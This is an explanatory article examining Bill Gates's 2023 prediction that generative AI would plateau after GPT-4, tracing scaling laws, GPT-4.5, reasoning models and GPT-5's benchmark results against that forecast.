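# Bill Gates's 2023 prediction that generative AI would plateau after GPT-4

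## What Gates said in October 2023, and why

In October 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the technology behind the chatbot ChatGPT had reached a plateau. He expected GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, not to be much better than GPT-4, but added that he might be wrong. Gates held no post at OpenAI, but he had been meeting its team since 2016 and still advised Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder. News sites in several countries picked up the remark within days.

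### The models and how OpenAI trained them

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network. Each GPT is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adapted to answer questions and do tasks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Kundu's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4. The news site Semafor put it at one trillion parameters, but no other source had confirmed that figure when The Decoder's *Large language models* repeated it.

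Users noticed the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck, a former Microsoft researcher, recalled in a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that GPT-3 had seemed to him to parrot the web, though in a nice way. An early version of GPT-4 could answer most questions from an advanced school biology exam.

Most of the work of making such a model is pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next will get a higher probability next time, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. The result is called a base model, and everything done to it afterwards is called post-training.

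Engineers track the progress of pretraining by its loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would have a lower loss, 0.71. The loss cannot fall to zero on real text, because real text is never perfectly predictable.

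The case for ever larger models rested on scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes, plotted their losses, and found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as the computation spent on training grows. One common form of the law is

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their experiments, and the computation needed grows roughly with N times D. The formula has no plateau in the sense of a point where improvement stops, though it does have a floor, E, which no amount of scaling removes. Improvement also gets steadily dearer. If a is 0.3, for instance, ten times the parameters halve the middle term, and it takes another tenfold increase to halve it again. Diminishing returns were therefore part of the scaling laws from the beginning, and somebody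 who pointed to them in 2023 was not thereby showing that the laws had failed.

It is harder to tell how much a given fall in loss helps users. As Raschka notes, the loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. It could keep falling as predicted while users saw little change, or a small fall could bring a skill they cared about.

### The interview

Gates spoke to *Handelsblatt* from Dakar, Senegal. The newspaper published in German, so the English quotations in circulation are translations, probably back into the language Gates had spoken. Interpretations of his remarks should therefore not depend much on any single word.

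The longest translated passages are in BizPac Review (2023), a conservative American news site. It quotes Gates as saying "We have reached a plateau" about OpenAI's GPT model. It presents the line about GPT-5 as the newspaper's account of his view: "The next version will not be much better than the current GPT-4", because development had reached a limit. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* adds that Gates saw many reasons to believe in a plateau. He acknowledged that "many good people" at OpenAI, including chief executive Sam Altman, were convinced that GPT-5 would be significantly better. He still thought that current generative AI had reached a ceiling, but admitted that he could be wrong.

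Gates judged major improvement against the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which The Decoder reports he called "incredible". BizPac Review reports that he did *not* call it that, but the "not" is almost certainly a mistake, since the contrast with GPT-5 makes no sense otherwise. *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI’s GPT-5 won’t be much better* (Das, 2023) also matches The Decoder's account. Gates's standard is demanding, because the leap took two generations and about four years of work, while GPT-5 would be only one generation after GPT-4. A model could fall well short of that leap and still be a large improvement.

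The reports also word Gates's prediction differently, which matters more than the slip. In Das's version, Gates anticipated an "initial stagnation", which suggests a temporary pause, while BizPac Review has only "stagnation".

*Handelsblatt* wrote that Gates "predicts rapid progress" for artificial intelligence, in BizPac Review's translation. He expected AI software to become accurate and cheap enough over the next two to five years to make new, reliable applications possible. He said that answering a query had once cost ten cents and now cost about three. He was thinking mainly of medicine: faster development of drugs and vaccines, and health advice by smartphone for people in developing countries.

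He was also relaxed about the shortage of computer chips at the time, when some of Nvidia's AI chips were selling for around $30,000 each. He told the newspaper that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and five to ten other companies were working on alternatives and that "the availability problem will be solved", but he gave no date. He thought nobody could know when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, would arrive.

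Gates's remaining forecast was that researchers would learn how the models work inside. "We know the algorithm, but we don't really know how it works", he said in The Decoder's translation, and he believed that researchers would fully solve this in "the next decade". The phrase is ambiguous but probably means within about ten years. In a summary attached to a copy of the same article at The Decoder, it means *not until* the next decade, which would put the answer in the 2030s. *Bill Gates stated two years ago that ChatGPT-5 will not be a revolution*, a 2025 article from the German gaming site Mein-MMO, quotes him as saying that "in the next decade, we will understand very precisely" what happens in AI. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* reports a bolder forecast from a podcast that the two mostly recorded before Altman's brief removal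 from OpenAI in November 2023. In it, Gates was "pretty sure" that people would understand how the models work within five years.

The gloomy and hopeful halves of the interview are in some tension. A model that makes fewer mistakes is a better model, so GPT-5 could be expected to show some of the promised gains in accuracy. Das reconciled the two halves by suggesting that AI would become more reliable without gaining major new features. This is a sensible interpretation, but it comes from Das. Gates may instead have meant that the next model would disappoint and that the gains in reliability would come later in the two to five years.

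### His reasons, and the reasons others gave for him

Gates's forecast was widely reported, but it came with very little argument. He spoke of a limit, and the reports of the interview give no mechanism for it. He did say that training a large language model was "pretty expensive", but his point about cost was mainly that it was coming down. In February 2023 he had told Alex Konrad of *Forbes* that OpenAI's machines would eventually cost tens of billions of dollars in hardware and training, and he had treated this as an expense OpenAI would have to pay.

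Other people gave reasons to expect a plateau, and later accounts easily confuse their arguments with his. Three of these arguments are serious, but none appears in the reports of what Gates told *Handelsblatt*. The first was economic. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*), so using a hundred times as much computation at the same price per unit would cost $10 billion. The second was that the best human writing is finite, and the companies had already used much of it. In the scaling formula, D then stops growing, and adding parameters reduces only one of the two terms that can shrink. The third was diminishing returns in general.

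Gates's access to people at OpenAI is weak evidence for the plateau because, by his own account, those who knew most about GPT-5 disagreed with him. The Decoder noted that he was familiar with OpenAI's leadership and its ideas, so he may have known more than he said. But there was no finished GPT-5 to judge yet, and outsiders did not know when OpenAI would start training it.

Gates had doubted language models before, and that time he gave a reason. He told Konrad that he used to argue with OpenAI's founders that their models would need an explicit representation of knowledge and "explicit forms of symbolic logic", meaning facts and rules set down in a form that a program can reason over step by step. A GPT has only statistical patterns spread over its parameters. The Decoder summarised this as a belief that models without symbolic logic would not scale, but Gates had given up that belief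 by February 2023. He said OpenAI had persuaded him with the "emergent behavior" that appeared as the models grew, and with its innovative use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well.

In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for college credit, on questions it had not been specifically trained for. In his March 2023 essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, he wrote that he had expected this to take two or three years, but it took a few months. He told Microsoft Research that the OpenAI team brought an early GPT-4 to dinner at his house, and that when it got one question wrong, the guests kept suspecting that they were wrong themselves.

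Bubeck had a similar shock in the same period. He had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason, and he brought Gates a problem he expected them to fail. Gates suggested trying it on the new model, which solved it immediately.

Gates had twice watched a supposed limit give way within months, and at first he saw no new one. "They're not hitting a boundary, nor are their competitors", he told Konrad in February 2023. He also spoke to *Handelsblatt* that month, more warmly than he would in October. Fortune (2023) reported that he said AI until then could read and write but "could not understand the content". Eight months later, he talked to the same newspaper about a plateau.

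It is not obvious what had changed. GPT-4 came out in March, but Gates had known it since the previous year. Perhaps he meant only progress up to GPT-4 when he spoke of no boundary, and progress beyond it when he predicted a plateau. The reports of the October interview do not show him returning to his old doubt about symbolic logic, although he plainly still thought that something was missing. In the podcast with Altman, he said that understanding how the models work would make both their training efficiency and their accuracy far better, a remark Slashdot also quotes. On that view, the plateau would last until researchers understood the models better.

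### Altman's remark of April 2023

People who agreed with Gates could even cite Altman, the head of OpenAI. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023, six months before Gates's prediction, Altman had declared "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". Taken alone, the remark sounds like a prediction of the same plateau, and the website Futurism discussed it under the words "Diminishing Returns".

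In the same sentence, Altman said OpenAI would "make them better in other ways". He was objecting to the number of parameters as a measure of progress. The Decoder reported that he compared the focus on parameter counts to chip makers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Phone chips later became far more powerful while their clock speed stopped mattering. He thought parameter counts might well keep rising, but that the focus should be on capability, which several smaller models working together might provide. Meyer added a suspicion from the news site VentureBeat that cost was also a motive.

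Altman and Gates both doubted that size alone would drive improvement in the next generation of models. Altman took this as a reason to look for improvement elsewhere and was confident of finding it, while Gates was not, at least for GPT-5. Scaling could also continue without more parameters, because a company can train a model of the same size on more text with more computation. The Decoder named models from DeepMind and Meta that had kept up with larger rivals through more data or a more efficient design.

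### How people took it

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The Decoder's headline kept to "not much better", which was already strong. Das wrote in a headline on 26 October that generative AI had "peaked", though the text below it described only an initial stagnation. A reader discussion headed *Bill Gates feels Generative AI has plateaued* went further, attributing to him the claim that GPT-5 "will not be any better". None of these headlines mentioned his hopeful forecasts or his admission that he could be wrong.

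Readers who sided with Gates mostly argued by analogy or from economics. One commenter in that discussion thought generative AI would develop like self-driving cars, where engineers solve the easy parts and then find the last tenth "insanely hard". The same commenter wrote that more computation might in principle solve the hard problems, but the pace would then depend on Nvidia's chips rather than on OpenAI. Others said GPT-4 already felt like a smaller step than GPT-3 had been, because it improved on things the older model could already do a little.

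A commenter in another copy of the thread disagreed, recalling that people had announced the same limit just before GPT-3.5, and that modest changes had then produced behaviour the experts did not expect. This is a fair warning about such announcements, but earlier wrong predictions do not make the next one wrong. A better objection was that the argument for a plateau depended on GPT-5 being just a larger GPT-4. Technically minded readers listed other ways to improve models, such as using programs that check each step of a model's working, or training data that a model generates by writing code and keeping what runs.

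Altman made a related case to Gates in person. He said in the podcast that GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways" and that the most important progress would perhaps come in reasoning. On reliability, he said that if GPT-4 is asked most questions 10,000 times, one of the answers will probably be pretty good, but the model cannot always identify it. If that is right, much of the ability was already in the model, and a method for bringing out the good answer could improve it greatly with no extra pretraining. Slashdot reported that Altman expected a "very steep improvement curve" for at least five or ten years.

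Gates still seemed to expect progress in the field. On 10 November, two weeks after the headlines about a peak, Taylor (2023) reported in *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant* that he expected everyone to have one within five years, whether or not they worked in an office. Gates said these assistants "will utterly change how we live".

### Three things the prediction could mean

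On the narrowest reading, Gates predicted that GPT-5 would barely beat GPT-4. This reading is closest to his words, and anyone can check the prediction by comparing the two models. The result depends on whether any clear improvement would prove him wrong, or only a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It also depends a little on which model OpenAI decides to name "GPT-5".

A broader reading is that scaling up pretraining no longer produced worthwhile gains. The talk of a limit in "GPT technology" supports this reading, as do most of the arguments that others supplied. The relevant evidence is the pretraining loss of later base models, the cost of lowering it, and whether users benefited from the spending. This reading could be right even if GPT-5 were excellent, provided the gains came from post-training.

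Headline writers went further and described generative AI as a whole as stalling. Gates's claim of a ceiling on current systems gave them some excuse, but in the same interview he forecast better accuracy within two to five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general standstill. Many people nevertheless thought he was predicting one. That claim is the easiest of the three to refute, since progress by any method would count against it.

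## From late 2023 to spring 2025: a slowdown in scaling and the arrival of reasoning models

For about a year after the *Handelsblatt* interview, Gates's forecast looked sound. Anthropic, Google and Meta caught up with GPT-4, but no company released a model that was clearly much more capable.

### The cluster around GPT-4

Comparing models over several years is awkward because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, wear out. Once the best models score near 100 percent, a test can no longer separate them. The research group Epoch AI tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that it computes for each model by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve:

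expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the overlapping results of many models, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard.

Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point increase means the same gain anywhere on the scale. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The index also has the same faults as benchmarks, since developers can train their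 models towards the tests.

GPT-4 scores 126.2 in Epoch AI's table. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released almost a year later, scores 126.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.8, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July, scores 129.0. The best of the group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out fifteen months after GPT-4 and scores less than four points higher, a gap smaller than the uncertainty on GPT-4's score alone.

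This is weak evidence of a plateau, because rivals catching up would produce the same pattern as a technology reaching its limit. As far as outsiders could tell, none of these models used vastly more computation than GPT-4, so nobody had yet tested Gates's claim.

### Orion

OpenAI was running that experiment under the code name Orion. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI employees had found Orion's improvement over GPT-4 smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3. Orion was apparently not reliably better at coding. Within days, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. By then he had left to start a company that was looking for other methods. He therefore had an interest in saying this, but he also knew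 the subject as well as anyone.

In December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had meant to release Orion as GPT-5. It said OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and neither gave the results its researchers had hoped for. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. In February 2025 Altman announced that Orion would instead come out as GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 would be a system incorporating OpenAI's newer reasoning technology. If the Journal was right, the change of name matters a good deal to Gates's prediction, because the model closest to what people had in mind in 2023, a bigger GPT made in much the same way, was not called GPT-5.

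OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It did not publish the computation used, which outsiders generally put at about ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it very likely exceeded even GPT-5's. OpenAI's announcement gave these scores:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% |
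| AIME 2024 (a hard school mathematics competition) | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% |

These gains are real, and those in science and factual knowledge are large, but they were expensive. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, scores 137.6 on the ECI, about eleven points above the original GPT-4. The mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113.0, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was nearly as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though the older scores are rough. The newer step took almost two years. Soon afterward, in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which used better methods to score 137.5 at a small fraction of the price.

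### The case against a slowdown

Altman responded to the reports of November 2024 by posting "there is no wall". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told investors that pretraining was still scaling but that this was no longer enough, a partial concession to the sceptics. Both men had a great deal of money at stake.

A better reply is that people should have expected GPT-4.5 to improve on GPT-4 by only about half as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about seventy times as much computation as GPT-3. Scaling laws relate performance to multiples of computation, so a tenfold increase is only slightly more than half of that step. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* made the comparison more exact by estimating how performance rises with pretraining computation and using that to predict how well GPT-4.5 should have performed. An alternative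 calculation, which started from GPT-4 and assumed that better methods make computation four times as effective each year, gave a very similar prediction.

Two years of such progress is equivalent to a 16-fold increase in computation. Since GPT-4.5 also used ten times the raw computation of GPT-4, it should have performed like a model trained with 160 times as much. Its defenders usually applied a less demanding standard.

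Ordinary models were also still improving when the gloomy reports appeared. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, over four points above the June version. Raschka later called pretraining in this period "boring" rather than stalled, because most of the attention had gone to reinforcement learning. A company can move its money to a method that gives more per dollar even if the old method hasn't failed, which explains why OpenAI might stop making ever bigger models. But Gates could still have been right that the next gains would not come from bigger models.

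### Gates refines his view

Gates's first widely reported remarks of 2024 did not revise the prediction. In January, Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* quoted him telling Altman that he had been "very skeptical" and "didn't expect ChatGPT to get so good". He said this on the podcast in which Altman named reasoning and reliability as the next gains, and most of the podcast dated from 2023. Gates was admitting to an earlier mistake, and he could be astonished by GPT-4 and still expect little from its successor.

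In a mid-2024 podcast interview, published as Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think*, the technology executive Adam Brotman pointed out that the leading models had clustered around GPT-4 and asked Gates directly about a plateau. Gates foresaw "probably two more turns of the crank on scaling", from video data and from synthetic data, which models themselves generate. He clearly expected both to help, which is more than he had conceded in October 2023, but he did not say how much improvement each would bring.

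But he thought scaling was "not the most interesting dimension". The big frontier was what he called metacognition: stepping back from a problem, judging how much the answer matters, planning an approach, choosing tools and checking the result. He said existing models did none of this properly because they just generated each token in sequence. He expected some progress "next year" but no complete solution for some time after that.

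His example was Sudoku, in which the solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Suppose the top left square could be a 3 or a 7 based on its own row, column and box, and only a long chain of deductions rules out the 3. A person works through those deductions before settling on a digit. A model that prints the finished grid from the top left must choose that digit first, using only the limited computation that goes into one token. If it chooses 3, it cannot go back and change it, so the finished grid will be wrong.

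Small errors also add up. If a model had a 98 percent chance of getting each of fifty empty squares right, and the errors were independent, it would complete the whole grid correctly only 36 percent of the time. A model can avoid many of these errors by writing out its working before it gives the grid. It can try the 3, run into a contradiction, then go back and try the 7. GPT-4 could already write out steps if a user asked, but it had little skill in using a long stretch of working, especially in noticing that an attempt had gone wrong.

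### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, a few months after Gates's remarks. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI has not published its full method. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess that OpenAI combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with further training on high-quality examples.

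The training starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and its reasoning differs between attempts because it picks each token partly at random. A program grades the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful chains of reasoning more likely and the failed ones less likely.

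In a simple version of the method, suppose that two of eight attempts are right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt is 0.75 above average, so the procedure makes its tokens more probable in proportion. Each failure is 0.25 below average, so its tokens become less probable. After many rounds on many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, including checking a result and abandoning a bad approach, without anyone having to write out the correct steps. If all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce, which is one reason a good base model still matters. Altman remarked that GPT-4 would probably produce a pretty good answer somewhere among 10,000 attempts, and this training can reinforce such answers.

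The other change is that when a user asks a question, the model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, so it uses far more computation on a hard problem than a model that answers at once. OpenAI's results for o1 show both effects. On the 2024 AIME competition, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent, with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring method to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

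o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA's science questions, while GPT-4o scored 51 percent. In competitive programming, OpenAI placed GPT-4o at the 11th percentile of human contestants and o1 at the 89th. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o here differ slightly from those it later published alongside GPT-4.5's. The gains were much more uneven outside such subjects, and human judges did not prefer the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for some writing tasks.

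OpenAI released o3, a stronger successor, in April 2025. It reported that large-scale reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that it had used ten times more computation both in training and in reasoning when answering. Scaling had therefore resumed outside pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already published its own method in January 2025, along with R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model as its ordinary DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out less than a month apart, and R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3.

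### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI's models allow a similar comparison on a larger scale. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, then compared those losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table below gives the losses and internal scores as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), with Epoch AI's public scores in the last column.

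| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet o3 finished 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than either but finished 12 points below o3. Its loss was about 0.876, compared with about 0.903 for GPT-4o, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose only from about 40.5 to 41.6 percent. That improvement added about ten points over GPT-4o, so small changes in loss can matter, but the reasoning models gained about twice as much without any such improvement in prediction.

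Reinforcement learning produced only part of the 22-point gain. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reasonably credits it with "much of the gain" rather than all of it, since o3 also used far more computation for each answer and OpenAI had improved other parts of its post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes more broadly that, apart from GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

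### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning models had only replaced the earlier gains from scaling, overall progress would have continued at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code.

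The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to curves that rise towards infinity. A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so they fitted each one only to the earlier models and checked how well it predicted the later ones, mainly over the following six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the test.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the trends across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for other models.

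A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best, with no break. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The exception is still worth taking seriously, because the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to grade.

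The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Within the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, longer chains of reasoning and more computation per answer, and the study cannot separate their effects. The date is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the ECI at April 2024, five months before o1, and the break in METR's time horizon at October. In late 2026, nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. This is consistent with reasoning models having caused the speed-up, if Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, but the claim that the whole field accelerated in 2024 is too strong.

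### Whether reasoning models refute Gates

By April 2025 the best model was about 21 ECI points above GPT-4, which refutes the claim headline writers attributed to Gates, that generative AI had stalled. Most of that gain came in the seven months after the first reasoning models appeared. The evidence against the claim that larger pretraining runs had stopped being worthwhile is much weaker. OpenAI's largest run produced a useful but very expensive model, which a smaller reasoning model then outperformed.

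Gates's mid-2024 account fits these events well. He had said that scaling would bring some further gains but that the larger ones would come from models that plan and check their work, and o1 did this sooner than he expected. He was less right about the mechanism. He thought progress would require changes to "the underlying reasoning algorithm", but o1 and o3 still produce one token after another. They learned in training to use those tokens to work through problems, which was enough to get around much of the difficulty in his Sudoku example.

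Gates's 2024 account was a good forecast, made a few months before o1 and with the benefit of whatever he had learned since 2023, but there is little evidence that he already meant in 2023 that GPT technology would need something like metacognition to get past a plateau. The account has some continuity with his old belief that language models would need explicit logic, and with his sense in 2023 that something was missing. But the reports of the *Handelsblatt* interview contain nothing about planning or checking answers, and in the podcast recorded the same year it was Altman who named reasoning as the next step. Gates had also told the newspaper that GPT-5 itself would not be much better, without making an exception for a GPT-5 built by a new method.

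## August 2025: GPT-5 compared with GPT-4, and its reception

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4 and almost two years after Gates's prediction. AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025) reported that people were watching the launch for signs of whether generative AI was advancing rapidly or hitting a plateau.

### What OpenAI released

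OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that sends each question to one of the two. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, the difficulty, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI keeps training the router on data from real use, such as how often people switch models by hand.

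GPT-5's fast model replaced GPT-4o and its reasoning model replaced o3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*. University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an essay first published in The Conversation on 11 August, speculated that the new reasoning model might only be a way of querying existing models repeatedly until they did better. OpenAI disclosed too little about GPT-5's training to settle the matter. But it reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while using 50 to 80 percent fewer output tokens, and repeated querying would normally need more.

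### Less training computation than GPT-4.5

Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had begun to improve models more per dollar than pretraining. Companies used to use about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a company cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies by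 benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model take more time and computation, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

OpenAI has not published the real figure, and the estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A larger model may also have written some of GPT-5's training data, and it is unclear whether that computation should count.

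If the estimate is right, GPT-5 is little evidence either way on whether scaling up pretraining still worked, and GPT-4.5 is the better test of that. The August release can still test the simplest version of Gates's forecast, that the model called GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4.

### The scores

Few people have run the original GPT-4 on the tests that matter now. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it could not get science or competition mathematics scores for the original March 2023 model, so it used later versions of GPT-4. The table below uses GPT-4o, released in 2024, where the original has no comparable score. GPT-4o is slightly stronger than the original, so those rows probably understate the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

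| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 49% (GPT-4o) | 86% | Epoch AI's results |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.3% (GPT-4o, 2024 contest) | 94.6% (2025 contest) | OpenAI's results; GPT-5 had no tools |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7% (GPT-4o) | 74.9% | OpenAI's results; GPT-5 attempted 477 tasks |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | Both models had tools |
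| ECI | 126.2 | 150.0 | Many benchmarks combined |

Only GPT-5 could reason at length, which affects every row of the table. OpenAI ran its tests at a high reasoning setting, which it describes as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. This is a fair way to judge whether the next product would be better, since reasoning was part of the product, but it would be unfair as a test of pretraining.

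The mathematics row compares two different years of the contest, but the difference in years can explain little of such a large gap. GPT-5 also solved 91 percent of a set of mock AIME problems that Epoch AI gave it.

*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, from the newsletter Obsolete, reports a larger gap in software repair, with 2.8 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, and 65 percent for GPT-5. Much of that difference is probably due to the program around the model. Results on this benchmark depend heavily on that program, especially on whether it lets the model open files, run the code and try again. GPT-4o scores only about three ECI points above GPT-4 Turbo, yet it scored 30.7 percent in OpenAI's test.

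### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure is the most useful for comparing models years apart, because its tasks range from seconds to many hours and neither model comes close to zero or full marks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The AI model then gets tools and six independent runs at each task, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

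probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β measures how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p follows by rearranging the formula, as in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

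horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with an h of 200 minutes and a β of 1 should succeed on a third of tasks that take a person 400 minutes. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability would be only 50 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

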